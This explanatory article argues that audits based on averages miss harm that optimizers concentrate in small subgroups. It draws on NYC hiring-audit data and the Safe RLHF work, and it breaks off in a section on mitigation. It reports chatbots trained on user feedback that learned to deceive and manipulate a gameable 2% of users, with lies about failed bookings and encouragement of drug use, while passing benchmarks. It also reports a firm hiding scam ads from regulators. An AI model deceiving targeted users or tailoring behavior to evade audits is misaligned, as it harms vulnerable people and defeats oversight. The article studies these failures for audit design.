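# Why audits based on averages miss harm that optimizers concentrate in small subgroups

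## What an aggregate behavioral audit measures

An audit of an automated system is a systematic check of whether the system meets criteria set in advance. Regulators, companies, journalists and researchers audit software that ranks job applicants, sets prices, recommends posts or answers questions. Often they cannot or need not look inside the software, so they feed it cases, then record and judge its outputs. A behavioral audit is an assessment of this kind, based on a system's inputs and outputs without relying on its internal workings. The method is older than AI. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* connects it with field experiments in the social sciences, including one from 2004 in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads with fictitious resumes. Without access to any employer's reasoning, they found that resumes with White-sounding names drew 50 percent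 more callbacks than identical resumes with African-American-sounding names.

An aggregate audit is a behavioral audit whose verdict is based on an average over the whole tested population or over a few broad groups. Auditors usually judge large sets of outputs this way. A system can treat most people well and a few very badly and still have a good average. Those few may form a subgroup, which is any part of the population picked out by a rule over people's attributes or situations, such as women over sixty or tenants who are behind on the rent. A subgroup counts even if nobody named it in advance. Subgroup size is the share of the population, or of all interactions, that falls in the subgroup. The behavior under audit often comes from an optimizer, which is a firm, algorithm or training process that selects behavior because it scores higher on some objective, such as profit or user ratings.

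### From test cases to a verdict

Suppose an insurer's chatbot answers policyholders' questions, and a regulator tolerates harmful advice in at most 2% of conversations. The auditor first picks test questions at random from last year's logs, say 5,000 of them. A random sample weights each subgroup by its share of the questions, so a group that sends one question in a thousand will supply about five of the 5,000.

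The auditor then puts the questions to the chatbot and collects the answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, represent the system as a function *f*. The auditor chooses inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and observes only the outputs *f*(*x*₁) to *f*(*x*ₙ). They compare this black-box access to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components. Graders score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The auditor averages the scores and compares the result with the limit. If 70 of the 5,000 answers are harmful, the rate is 1.4%, with a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points either way, and the chatbot passes.

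When the measured rate is closer to the limit, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption. With 95 harmful answers, the measured rate is 1.9%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.3%. The chatbot passes if the regulator presumes compliance until someone disproves it, but fails if the insurer has to prove compliance. In either case, the regulator doesn't learn who received the harmful answers, because the average is the same whether those answers were spread across all policyholders or went to one kind of policyholder.

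### Why auditors use averages

Auditors use aggregate behavioral tests partly because they are practical. A black-box test exposes no trade secrets, and Cen and Alur point out that an auditor can rerun it after the developer changes the model's architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Averaging the results gives each system a single number, so a regulator can compare ten vendors, or this year's version with last year's.

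Averages over many cases are also more stable than figures for small groups. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), Tomar audited prediction models on US census survey data, comparing groups defined by both race and sex and excluding any group with fewer than 25 people in the test set. Even so, the worst-off group differed in 58.4% of comparisons between two runs of the same ordinary model that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the rows sampled. When an auditor names the worst-off group, the result will therefore often reflect noise.

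Perhaps the most attractive property of an average is that an auditor can compute it from a definition of harm and a sample, without a theory of who might be harmed. Anyone who wants results by subgroup has to specify the subgroups, and combining attributes produces more subgroups with fewer people in each. Choosing an average beforehand also gives the audited firm some protection against an auditor who keeps dividing the data until something looks bad. Anyone proposing a replacement for the aggregate audit has to address both advantages.

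### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring and promotion software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The law bars employers from screening candidates with software that largely replaces human judgment, called an automated employment decision tool, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the audit must calculate.

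Auditors must compare candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, using the categories that employers already report to the federal government. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate (the number who advance divided by the number who applied) and divides it by the highest rate of any category. The result is the impact ratio. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, note that this measure is practical because nobody has to know which candidates were truly qualified. They work at Eticas, a firm that sells such audits, but they call the ratio limited and misleading as a sole test of fairness, because equal selection rates do not establish that a tool judged qualifications accurately.

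The law sets no minimum ratio. The customary yardstick is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Applied to the worked example in the city's rule, which has 2,571 applicants, it gives different answers depending on the categories:

| Categories compared | Lowest impact ratio | Category with that ratio | Applicants in it |
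|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.979 | Women | 1,181 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.84 | Black or African American | 390 |
| Sex and race or ethnicity combined | 0.789 | Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 |
| Combined, without categories under 2% | 0.806 | Black or African American men | 226 |

The last row reflects a rule that lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Three of the fourteen combined categories in the example are that small, and dropping them raises the lowest reported ratio from below four-fifths to above it, for the same tool and applicants. Dropping them is defensible here because ratios for such small groups are unstable. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But stability depends on the number of people in a category, not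 their share of the data. In a pool of a million applicants, a category just under the 2% cutoff would hold nearly 20,000 people, enough for a firm estimate, and the auditor could still omit it. The cutoff of 25 people that Tomar used is better suited to excluding unstable ratios.

When an audit omits a category's impact ratio, the published summary must still give the auditor's justification, the category's number of applicants and its selection rate, so a determined reader can work out the ratio. In practice the exclusion tends to fall on the same people. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino find that eight of the sixteen combinations of race and sex they list from the city's 2020 census each make up less than 2% of the population, and together include about 346,000 residents. Applicant pools differ from the resident population, so the census is only a guide, but published audits fit the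 pattern. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024, and found that the 2% rule frequently left Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants without an impact ratio.

In 53% of the audits in the same collection, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. So even a modest division of the population revealed disparities that a coarser one missed. Missing data could make these figures too high or too low. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing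 data had belonged to the group in question. They concede that this is unlikely. If those applicants resembled the ones with known data, the share would be 28%.

The data introduce two further kinds of averaging. Employers who use the same tool may pool their records, and they need not have been hiring for the same type of position, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A tool that screens out one group at one employer can look acceptable once the calculation includes applicants to ten other employers. For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor reports the share of each category that scored above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure, like the comparison of mean scores in an earlier draft, misses differences in the rest of the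 distribution. An employer who interviews only the top 5% could interview almost nobody from a category whose members score above the median as often as everyone else.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law does not require employers to take any specific action based on an audit's findings, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review in which the New York State Comptroller judged the system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, where department staff had found one. Better enforcement would make the required ratios more reliable, but they would still cover only the required categories.

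### Neglect and harm that pays

A subgroup can fare badly for two different reasons. One is neglect, where the system serves the subgroup poorly because its members are rare in the data or because nobody tried to serve them well. Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023) describe in *Centering the Margins* how this happens in machine learning. When developers train a model to do well on an aggregate metric, common cases dominate the metric and the model fits them best. To measure the effect, the researchers ran software that detects toxic comments on about 20,000 comments from news sites. Its mean squared error was up to 70.4% higher on the 5% of comments that mentioned the most unusual demographic groups or sets of groups than on the rest.

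The other reason is that an optimizer gains by harming the subgroup. This can be distinguished from neglect by imagining that someone repairs the harm for free and asking how the optimizer's score would change. A toxicity detector that began handling rare groups well would score slightly better, whereas a seller who stopped overcharging customers who never compare prices would earn less. An insurer that saves money by not supporting a minority language falls in between, because it profits from neglect. Whether it counts as one or the other depends on what the repair would have cost.

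An optimizer can cause harm that improves its score without anyone intending it. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 Facebook's ranking of posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji, which the optimizer had promoted because they scored well, were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The case illustrates that an auditor with only inputs and outputs cannot see the objective or establish what the developers intended. That limit also matters for harm in subgroups, although the harm at Facebook was not confined to one.

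Neglect is easier for an auditor to look for than harm that the optimizer is rewarded for, because rarity is a clue. Raman and colleagues found the poorly served comments by searching for statistical outliers, without first deciding which groups to examine. Fixing neglect also serves the developer's interest, or at least doesn't work against it, since more data on the neglected group improves the system's overall performance. Rewarded harm offers no comparable clue. It occurs wherever the reward for it is high, which depends on the objective and on what the optimizer can use to tell people apart. A better optimizer with more data about each person will find those cases more reliably.

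The harmed subgroups do not have to follow familiar demographic lines. Personalized pricing is a plausible example. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's City Council voted in November 2026 to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods, though the vote does not establish that any particular subgroup was paying too much. A seller with access to browsing and purchase histories has little reason to sort customers by race or sex if those histories predict more directly who will accept a high price. The customers who pay most may then be a mixture of every race and both sexes, and an auditor who compared average prices across the categories of Local Law 144 could find no difference.

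Most audits still compare demographic groups. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring, that established measures compare protected groups, and that discovering unlisted harms gets too little attention. A bill introduced in New York City on November 12, 2026 comes closer to describing the people whom an optimizer might exploit. As WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains, the bill would let the city move faster against practices that take unfair advantage of a consumer's "lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity". Companies seldom record those traits, so an auditor would have to identify the members of that subgroup before calculating an average for it.

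## How optimization concentrates harm under an average limit

A limit on average harm restricts the total harm a system does, but only loosely restricts how much of it falls on any one subgroup, especially a small one. If harming some people improves an optimizer's objective more than harming others, it can score higher by concentrating harm on those people while staying within the limit.

### The dilution formula

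Divide the population into subgroups that do not overlap. Let *a* be a subgroup's size and *h* its harm rate, the share of its members whom the system harms. The average harm rate *H* is the sum, over all *k* subgroups, of size times harm rate:

*H* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*h*ₖ

Suppose a system passes the audit if *H* is at most a limit *t*. No term in the sum is negative, so no single subgroup can contribute more than *t*. A subgroup of size *a* can therefore have a harm rate of up to *t*/*a*, or 100% if *a* is at most *t*. Under the insurance regulator's limit of 2%, policyholders who send 10% of the questions could receive harmful answers 20% of the time. If policyholders who send 1% of the questions received only harmful answers, that would use just half of the limit.

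The ceiling of *t*/*a* assumes that the system harms nobody else. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, allows for a background rate. If people outside the subgroup suffer harm at a rate *h*₀ below the limit, the average stays under *t* as long as

*a* < (*t* − *h*₀) / (*h* − *h*₀)

If the limit on the average harm rate is 5%, and the rate is 15% in the subgroup and 2% elsewhere, the subgroup could make up 23% of all cases before the average reached the limit.

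deVadoss also calculated how often such a system would pass an audit that leaves a margin for sampling error. When the subgroup makes up 10% of cases, an audit of 400 cases passes the system 33% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 cases passes it 91% of the time. The failure rates are invented, but the direction of the result is general. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of an average that really is within the limit, so the system passes more often. A small sample may also miss a subgroup altogether, but dilution would hide the harm even from an auditor who tested everyone.

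### The most profitable use of a harm limit

The formula gives the most harm that a subgroup could suffer. Whether a system comes close to that depends on what its optimizer gains. Let the optimizer gain *r* for each person it harms, with *r* differing by subgroup. It chooses the harm rates that maximize its gain per head of population,

*a*₁*h*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂*r*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*h*ₖ*r*ₖ

while keeping *H* at or below *t* and every harm rate between 0 and 1.

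Each person harmed uses up the same amount of the limit, but harming people in some subgroups brings in more than in others. Suppose a policy harms some people in a subgroup with a low *r* while sparing some in a subgroup with a high *r*. Shifting harm from the first subgroup to the second, by a small share *ε* of the population, leaves *H* unchanged and raises the gain by *ε* times the difference in *r*, so the original policy was not the best one. The best policy therefore harms everyone in the subgroup with the highest *r*, then moves on to the next highest, until it has used up the limit or no subgroup with a positive *r* remains. Computer scientists call this the fractional knapsack problem, after the task of filling a bag of fixed capacity by packing whatever is worth most per kilogram first.

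As an illustration with invented numbers, take a population of three subgroups and a limit of 1%:

| Subgroup | Size | Gain per person harmed | Harm rate at the optimum | Gain at the optimum | Gain if harm is 1% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 10 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| B | 2% | 4 | 25% | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| C | 97.5% | 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Whole population | 100% | | 1% | 0.07 | 0.0062 |

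Harming everyone in A uses half the limit. The other half is enough to harm a quarter of B. The optimizer gains 0.07 per person in the population, about eleven times the 0.006 it would gain by spreading 1% harm evenly. Both policies have an average harm rate of 1%, so an aggregate audit scores them the same.

In the example, every group except B is harmed either always or never, and the optimum has this form in general. A classical result about decisions under constraints is that an optimal policy needs to mix at most one more deterministic policy than there are constraints. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) sharpens this result for networks of sensors. The example has a single limit, so the optimizer needs at most two policies. It follows "harm only A" three-quarters of the time and "harm A and B" the rest.

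A stricter limit reduces the total harm but can leave the worst-off subgroup no better off. If the regulator halved the limit to 0.5%, the optimizer would harm no one in B but still harm everyone in A. Members of A would benefit only from a limit below 0.5%.

A penalty produces the same pattern. An optimizer that incurs a penalty *λ* for each person it harms will harm only the subgroups whose *r* is greater than *λ*. With any *λ* between 4 and 10, it harms all of A and nobody else.

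### Average limits in language-model training

Developers of language models solve a version of this problem when they train for safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's judgments which responses they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) added a second model that scores each response's harmfulness, or cost, and maximized reward subject to a limit on cost. The initial formulation applied the limit to every response, but safety is hard to guarantee for all possible responses, so the researchers limited the average cost instead. They enforced that limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty like *λ* above, which training adjusts depending on whether the average exceeds the limit.

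In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a flaw in average limits that they call "safety compensation". A response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less, and costs can be negative. If a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, although the second answer is unsafe. An average limit is therefore more permissive than a limit on the harm rate, because an extremely cautious answer to one user can offset a harmful answer to another.

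In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model that already met the average limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the same limit did not make it safer. Training that penalized every unsafe response and gave no credit for extra caution elsewhere reduced the number of unsafe responses. This is evidence that training under an average limit can leave harm in place when caution elsewhere offsets it. It is not evidence that such training concentrates harm on a few people, because nearly half of all responses is far from a small subgroup.

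Some researchers deliberately keep the average limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a limit on each response would force training to focus on the worst case, making optimization brittle. Others have tried intermediate approaches. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one method that replaces the average limit with a high-confidence safety guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

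### A separate limit for each subgroup

Another intermediate option is to apply the limit to each subgroup. In the illustration, a separate 1% limit on A, B and C limits the optimizer to 1% of what it would gain by harming everyone, or about 0.006, which is the same as it gains by spreading harm evenly. Sparing C no longer lets it harm A more, so concentrating harm has no advantage. The average harm rate can still be as high as 1%, but the optimizer loses about 91% of its gain.

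This protection covers only the subgroups the auditor defines, because the dilution formula applies again inside each one. Members of A make up one person in 200, and a 1% limit allows the optimizer to harm one in 100 of them, or one in 20,000 of the population. If it can pick out the most lucrative hundredth of A, it can harm everyone in that group and still meet every limit.

Limits also have to cover everywhere harm could move. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints 2025 reports on Meta's internal documents. Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of its advertisers. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed that advertiser's ads more often in other countries. According to an internal document from March 2025,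 the revenue had moved to the remaining countries and the harm would move too.

### What concentration requires

An optimizer has a reason to concentrate harm in a small subgroup only if gains differ between subgroups and the largest gains come from a small one. If *r* were 3 for everyone in the illustration, any way of using up the limit would gain 0.03. If the largest gains came from C, the optimizer would harm about 1.03% of C and nobody else, which is close to an even spread.

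The optimizer must also be able to tell subgroups apart, but only roughly. Suppose it has only a crude signal that flags 1% of the population, half of them the members of A and half people from C. Harming everyone flagged would gain 0.0525 per head, three-quarters of the gain possible with perfect information.

How well an optimizer can tell people apart depends on the information it receives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model generally has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average. When users give the ratings, their messages reveal something about the rater. In the paper's simulations, chatbots learned to target the users who could be misled.

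Finally, the audit must let good treatment of some people offset harm to others. An overall average allows this across the whole population, and averages over a few broad groups allow it within each group. For example, if A's members are spread evenly across both sexes and every race, the optimum in the illustration has a harm rate of 1% in each of those groups.

### Reward without audit pressure

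Harm can become concentrated even without an audit. Suppose that harming people in B and C costs the optimizer money, because they complain or leave, while harming people in A is still profitable. The optimizer then harms everyone in A and nobody else. If an auditor later applies a 1% limit, the system passes with an average of 0.5%, although nobody designed it to pass.

Meta's advertising system may concentrate harm in this way. According to the documents in the Reuters reports, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system is designed to match ads to a user's interests. The average number of scam ads per user would hide the difference between users who click on them and users who don't. Meta told Reuters that the documents presented "a selective view" of its approach to fraud.

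The company has also made suspected scammers pay more to win its ad auctions, a policy it calls "penalty bids". It said scam reports and ad revenue both fell in testing. If the surcharge works like the penalty *λ*, it should drive out the least profitable scams first, leaving those that earn the most from each person who sees them.

Optimization can also leave a subgroup badly served when the harm brings no gain. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the hypothetical example of a lender that uses machine learning to predict who will repay a mortgage. Members of a protected community, *S*, are on average financially disadvantaged and unlikely to repay. An algorithm that maximizes the lender's returns might devote its resources to learning about applicants outside *S*, for whom better predictions earn more, and give everyone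 in *S* the same low score.

Suppose a fifth of the people in *S* would repay. If everyone in *S* gets a score of 20%, an audit that compares average predicted repayment with actual repayment in *S* finds no error. But a lender that approves only applicants with high scores refuses everyone in *S* who would have repaid. Multicalibration, the standard that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose, would also require accurate predictions for those qualified members if a rule in the chosen class identifies them.

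The lender's algorithm solves the same kind of problem as the optimizer in the illustration, but it allocates limited learning effort instead of permitted harm. It puts each unit of effort where the return is highest, so a small or poor community may never receive any. This is neglect, since free and accurate predictions for *S* would let the lender make more loans that people repay.

### Selection by audit score

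A developer can also concentrate harm by choosing among finished systems. Suppose it trains a hundred versions of a product, discards those with an average harm rate above 1% and keeps the most profitable of the rest. If one version concentrates harm as in the optimum above and another spreads the same harm evenly, the first earns 0.07 and the second 0.006, so the developer keeps the first, even if nobody knows why it earns more.

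Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether fairness limits on broad groups leave harm in smaller ones. They trained classifiers on four datasets (violent crime in US communities, bar exam results, student performance and income) to be accurate while equalizing false positive rates between groups defined by a single attribute, such as race or gender. They then searched for subgroups defined by several attributes at once, and often found ones whose false positive rates broke the standard, though nothing in the training was intended to harm them. The limits on broad groups failed to prevent this unfairness, but the experiment does not establish that they caused it, because classifiers trained without any fairness limit often broke the standard as well.

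Choosing the model with the best test result can also mean choosing one that did well by luck. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates of favorable predictions, and repeated the training on ten random splits of the data. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20%, about twice that of the other types. On one split, however, its gap was only 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A developer who tested only on that split would have picked logistic regression as the fairest, either by accident or to avoid a real search.

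Firms often have good reason to search for better scores. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* notes that US regulators have at times encouraged them to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities. Such a search is useful if the score measures what people care about. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) gives an example where it does not, involving models that check other models' work, called verifiers. Each component of a verifier is meant to detect one kind of failure, but choosing components by an aggregate score can favor one that reflects other kinds of failure over one that better detects its own.

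### Deliberate design

Some firms know what an auditor will examine and can treat those cases better. Regulators in Japan checked for scam ads by searching Meta's public ad database. Reuters reported that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Internal documents described the aim as making problem ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta replied that the cleanup reduced real scams because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the database. Both accounts can be true, because deleting the ads helped users who would have seen them but also made the search results a worse guide to the ads that nobody searched for.

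A firm can also understate how common the harmful cases are if the auditor relies on the firm's own description of how people use the system. The firm can then report a smaller *a* for a subgroup without changing how it treats that subgroup. In deVadoss's simulation, letting firms do this raised the chance of passing from 0.2% to 46% among firms whose true failure rate was above the limit.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for systems that look fair to each broad group but treat a smaller subgroup badly, whether this is "intentional or inadvertent". Intent still matters for blame and for the remedy. Changing the reward may be enough when no one intended the harm, but a firm that designed its system around the audit can do so again.

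### When harm is likely to stay spread out

The derivation assumes that *r* stays the same however many members of a subgroup the optimizer harms. Often *r* will fall as more members are harmed, for example because victims warn each other or attract press attention. The optimizer then moves on to other subgroups before it has harmed everyone in the first. Harm is still heaviest where the optimizer gains most from it, but it spreads across more subgroups.

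Language-model training also discourages extremes, because the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, multiplied by a number *β*. The optimum then multiplies the original model's odds of harming a person by *e* raised to the power (*r* − *λ*)/*β*. If the original model is equally likely to harm any person, the odds of harm in A are *e* to the power 9.5/*β* times the odds in C, a factor of about 116 when *β* is 2 but only 1.6 when *β* is 20. A strong enough penalty therefore keeps harm nearly even, but it also prevents the model from learning much else.

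A model may also apply what it has learned beyond the people or situations where doing so is rewarded. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on many unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. An aggregate audit has a better chance of catching harm that spreads this way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misbehavior as broad but uneven across test questions, so an average could still understate the worst of it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, which makes it hard to predict whether a given training process will produce concentrated or diffuse harm.

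## Language models trained on feedback from users who can be misled

A company that runs a chatbot can train its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks are free to collect and reflect what users like, but some people like replies that harm them. In 2024 Williams and colleagues simulated this kind of training with a population in which a few users were gameable, meaning that they gave positive feedback to harmful responses. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize and harm them while behaving properly with everyone else. This was the first experiment in which training led a language model to roughly the optimum derived above, which is to harm only the people from whom it gains most.

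### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment (a type of situation), each with a new opening. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. To imitate how rarely real users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers counted only the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes approved replies more likely and rejected replies less likely. The updated model held the next round. Training continued until ratings stopped rising, and the researchers evaluated the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would choose that one.

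There were four environments. In therapy-talk, users tell a counseling chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and gameable users want permission to carry on. In action-advice, users are undecided about doing something harmful, such as skipping their medication. Those who go ahead enjoy it at first, so they tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In booking-assistance, the chatbot's booking tool always fails, but users cannot see the error message and dislike being told about the failure. In political-questions, users reveal their views in how they phrase a question, and they like answers that agree with them.

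At first, the researchers made every user gameable. Before training, the model had rarely behaved harmfully except in some action-advice conversations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behavior in all four environments. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea, and it told customers that it had booked tables when the booking had failed. The speed surprised the researchers because KTO cannot search for such replies and can only reinforce those that come up by chance and score well.

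### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Assuming that every user is gameable is least realistic in therapy-talk, because many people who seek help would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore added users who rated sound advice highly. Every therapy-talk conversation opened with notes on the user's age, occupation, personal history and character traits, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The traits of gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and those of the other users implied independence.

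The researchers then reduced the share of gameable users to as little as 2%, and the model still learned to target them. They gave the trained model the same message from two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. When the notes described Mateo as independent, the model praised him for recognizing the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. It advised the gullible version to yell more often and with more passion.

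Average ratings from the two kinds of therapy-talk user show why the selective policy wins:

| Model | Rating by gameable users | Rating by other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |

In a population with 2% gameable users, the model in the last row would have an average rating of about 1.6, because it offends nearly everyone. The selective model averages 7.1, compared with 6.7 before training, so an auditor who tracked user satisfaction would see an improvement. An auditor who tracked average harm could also miss the problem. If the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, its average harm rate would be 2%, within the limit in the insurance example.

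Gameable users rated the selective model 6.50, well short of 8.61, so the model may not have exploited them as fully as it could. But ratings measure harm only indirectly. In a post about the paper, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers report that harm to gameable users barely differed as the share of such users changed. They suggest that the number of gameable users in the training data may matter more than their share. If so, small subgroups are easier to target at a large scale, since 0.01% of ten million rated conversations is still a thousand examples.

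Having only a small minority of gameable users in training also seems to have kept the harm from spreading to other tasks. The therapy model trained only on gameable users got much higher ratings than the original model on political questions, which it had never trained on (9.56 against 6.76). When 2% of the training users were gameable, the model's ratings stayed within 0.2 points of the original's in all three other environments.

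### Removing the label

Describing a user as gullible in the notes comes close to telling the model whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues also tested four other arrangements, each with half of the users gameable. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than it had when the notes described users as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

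The second arrangement had no notes, but the users' messages differed fairly clearly, and the model again learned quickly. In the third, the differences were subtle, and the model had trouble telling users apart until it saw a second message. In the fourth, the opening messages were identical, so only later replies could reveal who was gameable. In the last two arrangements, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. When the model mistakes other users for gameable ones, harm spreads beyond the subgroup and becomes easier to detect.

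How well these results carry over to a small minority depends on how strong the cues about each user are. The researchers note that when the cues are ambiguous, the expected reward from a harmful reply depends on how common gameable users are. The ratings in the table give a rough threshold. A harmful reply gains 4.3 points with a gameable user (8.61 minus 4.30) and loses 5.4 points with anyone else (6.79 minus 1.42), so it raises the expected rating only if the user is at least 55% likely to be gameable. When half of users are gameable, a slight hint is enough. When 2% are, the cue must be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among others. An explicit note about the user can be that strong, but a turn of phrase may not be. The experiments are therefore evidence that a model can target a 2% minority when it has good information about each user, but they don't show whether it would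 do so with subtle cues alone. The researchers used the notes partly as a stand-in for what a chatbot could gather about a person over a very long conversation.

The model that graded replies counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only when it was told that the user was gullible. In an ordinary audit, a grader who doesn't know who received a reply may make the same mistake.

### What standard benchmarks missed

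Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on three public benchmarks. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One of them tests whether a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer, and the other whether its feedback on a poem, argument or solution shifts when the user claims to like or dislike it, or to have written it. The third benchmark asks a model to complete a sentence 25 times and records how often at least one completion is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three:

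| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

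The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on the benchmarks because their prompts contain no notes about the user. The test therefore includes no recognizably gameable users whose results an average could dilute, and adding more such prompts would not change the result. The benchmarks also measure only some kinds of harm. The booking model had learned to lie about reservations, but its scores did not change. The action-advice model scored better than the original on every benchmark while persuading more users to do harmful things.

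An auditor could add the missing cues to benchmark prompts. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers guessed that including the gameable users' traits would produce much more sycophantic and toxic results. An informal test in the paper supports this guess. A trained model advised an anonymous user against trying methamphetamine, but recommended it when the prompt included two lines about the user's dependence on the chatbot. The 2004 resume experiment used the same method, changing only the name.

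But the auditor has to know which detail to change. In the favorite-color experiment, that detail was a fondness for red, which an auditor would be unlikely to test. Williams and colleagues compare the learned behavior to a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular input. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but this behavior arose from ordinary feedback.

### Safety data and filtering

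The researchers tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to continue safety training by mixing in examples from two public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behavior, but they did improve the benchmark scores (fourth row of the table). A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the model was safer than the original.

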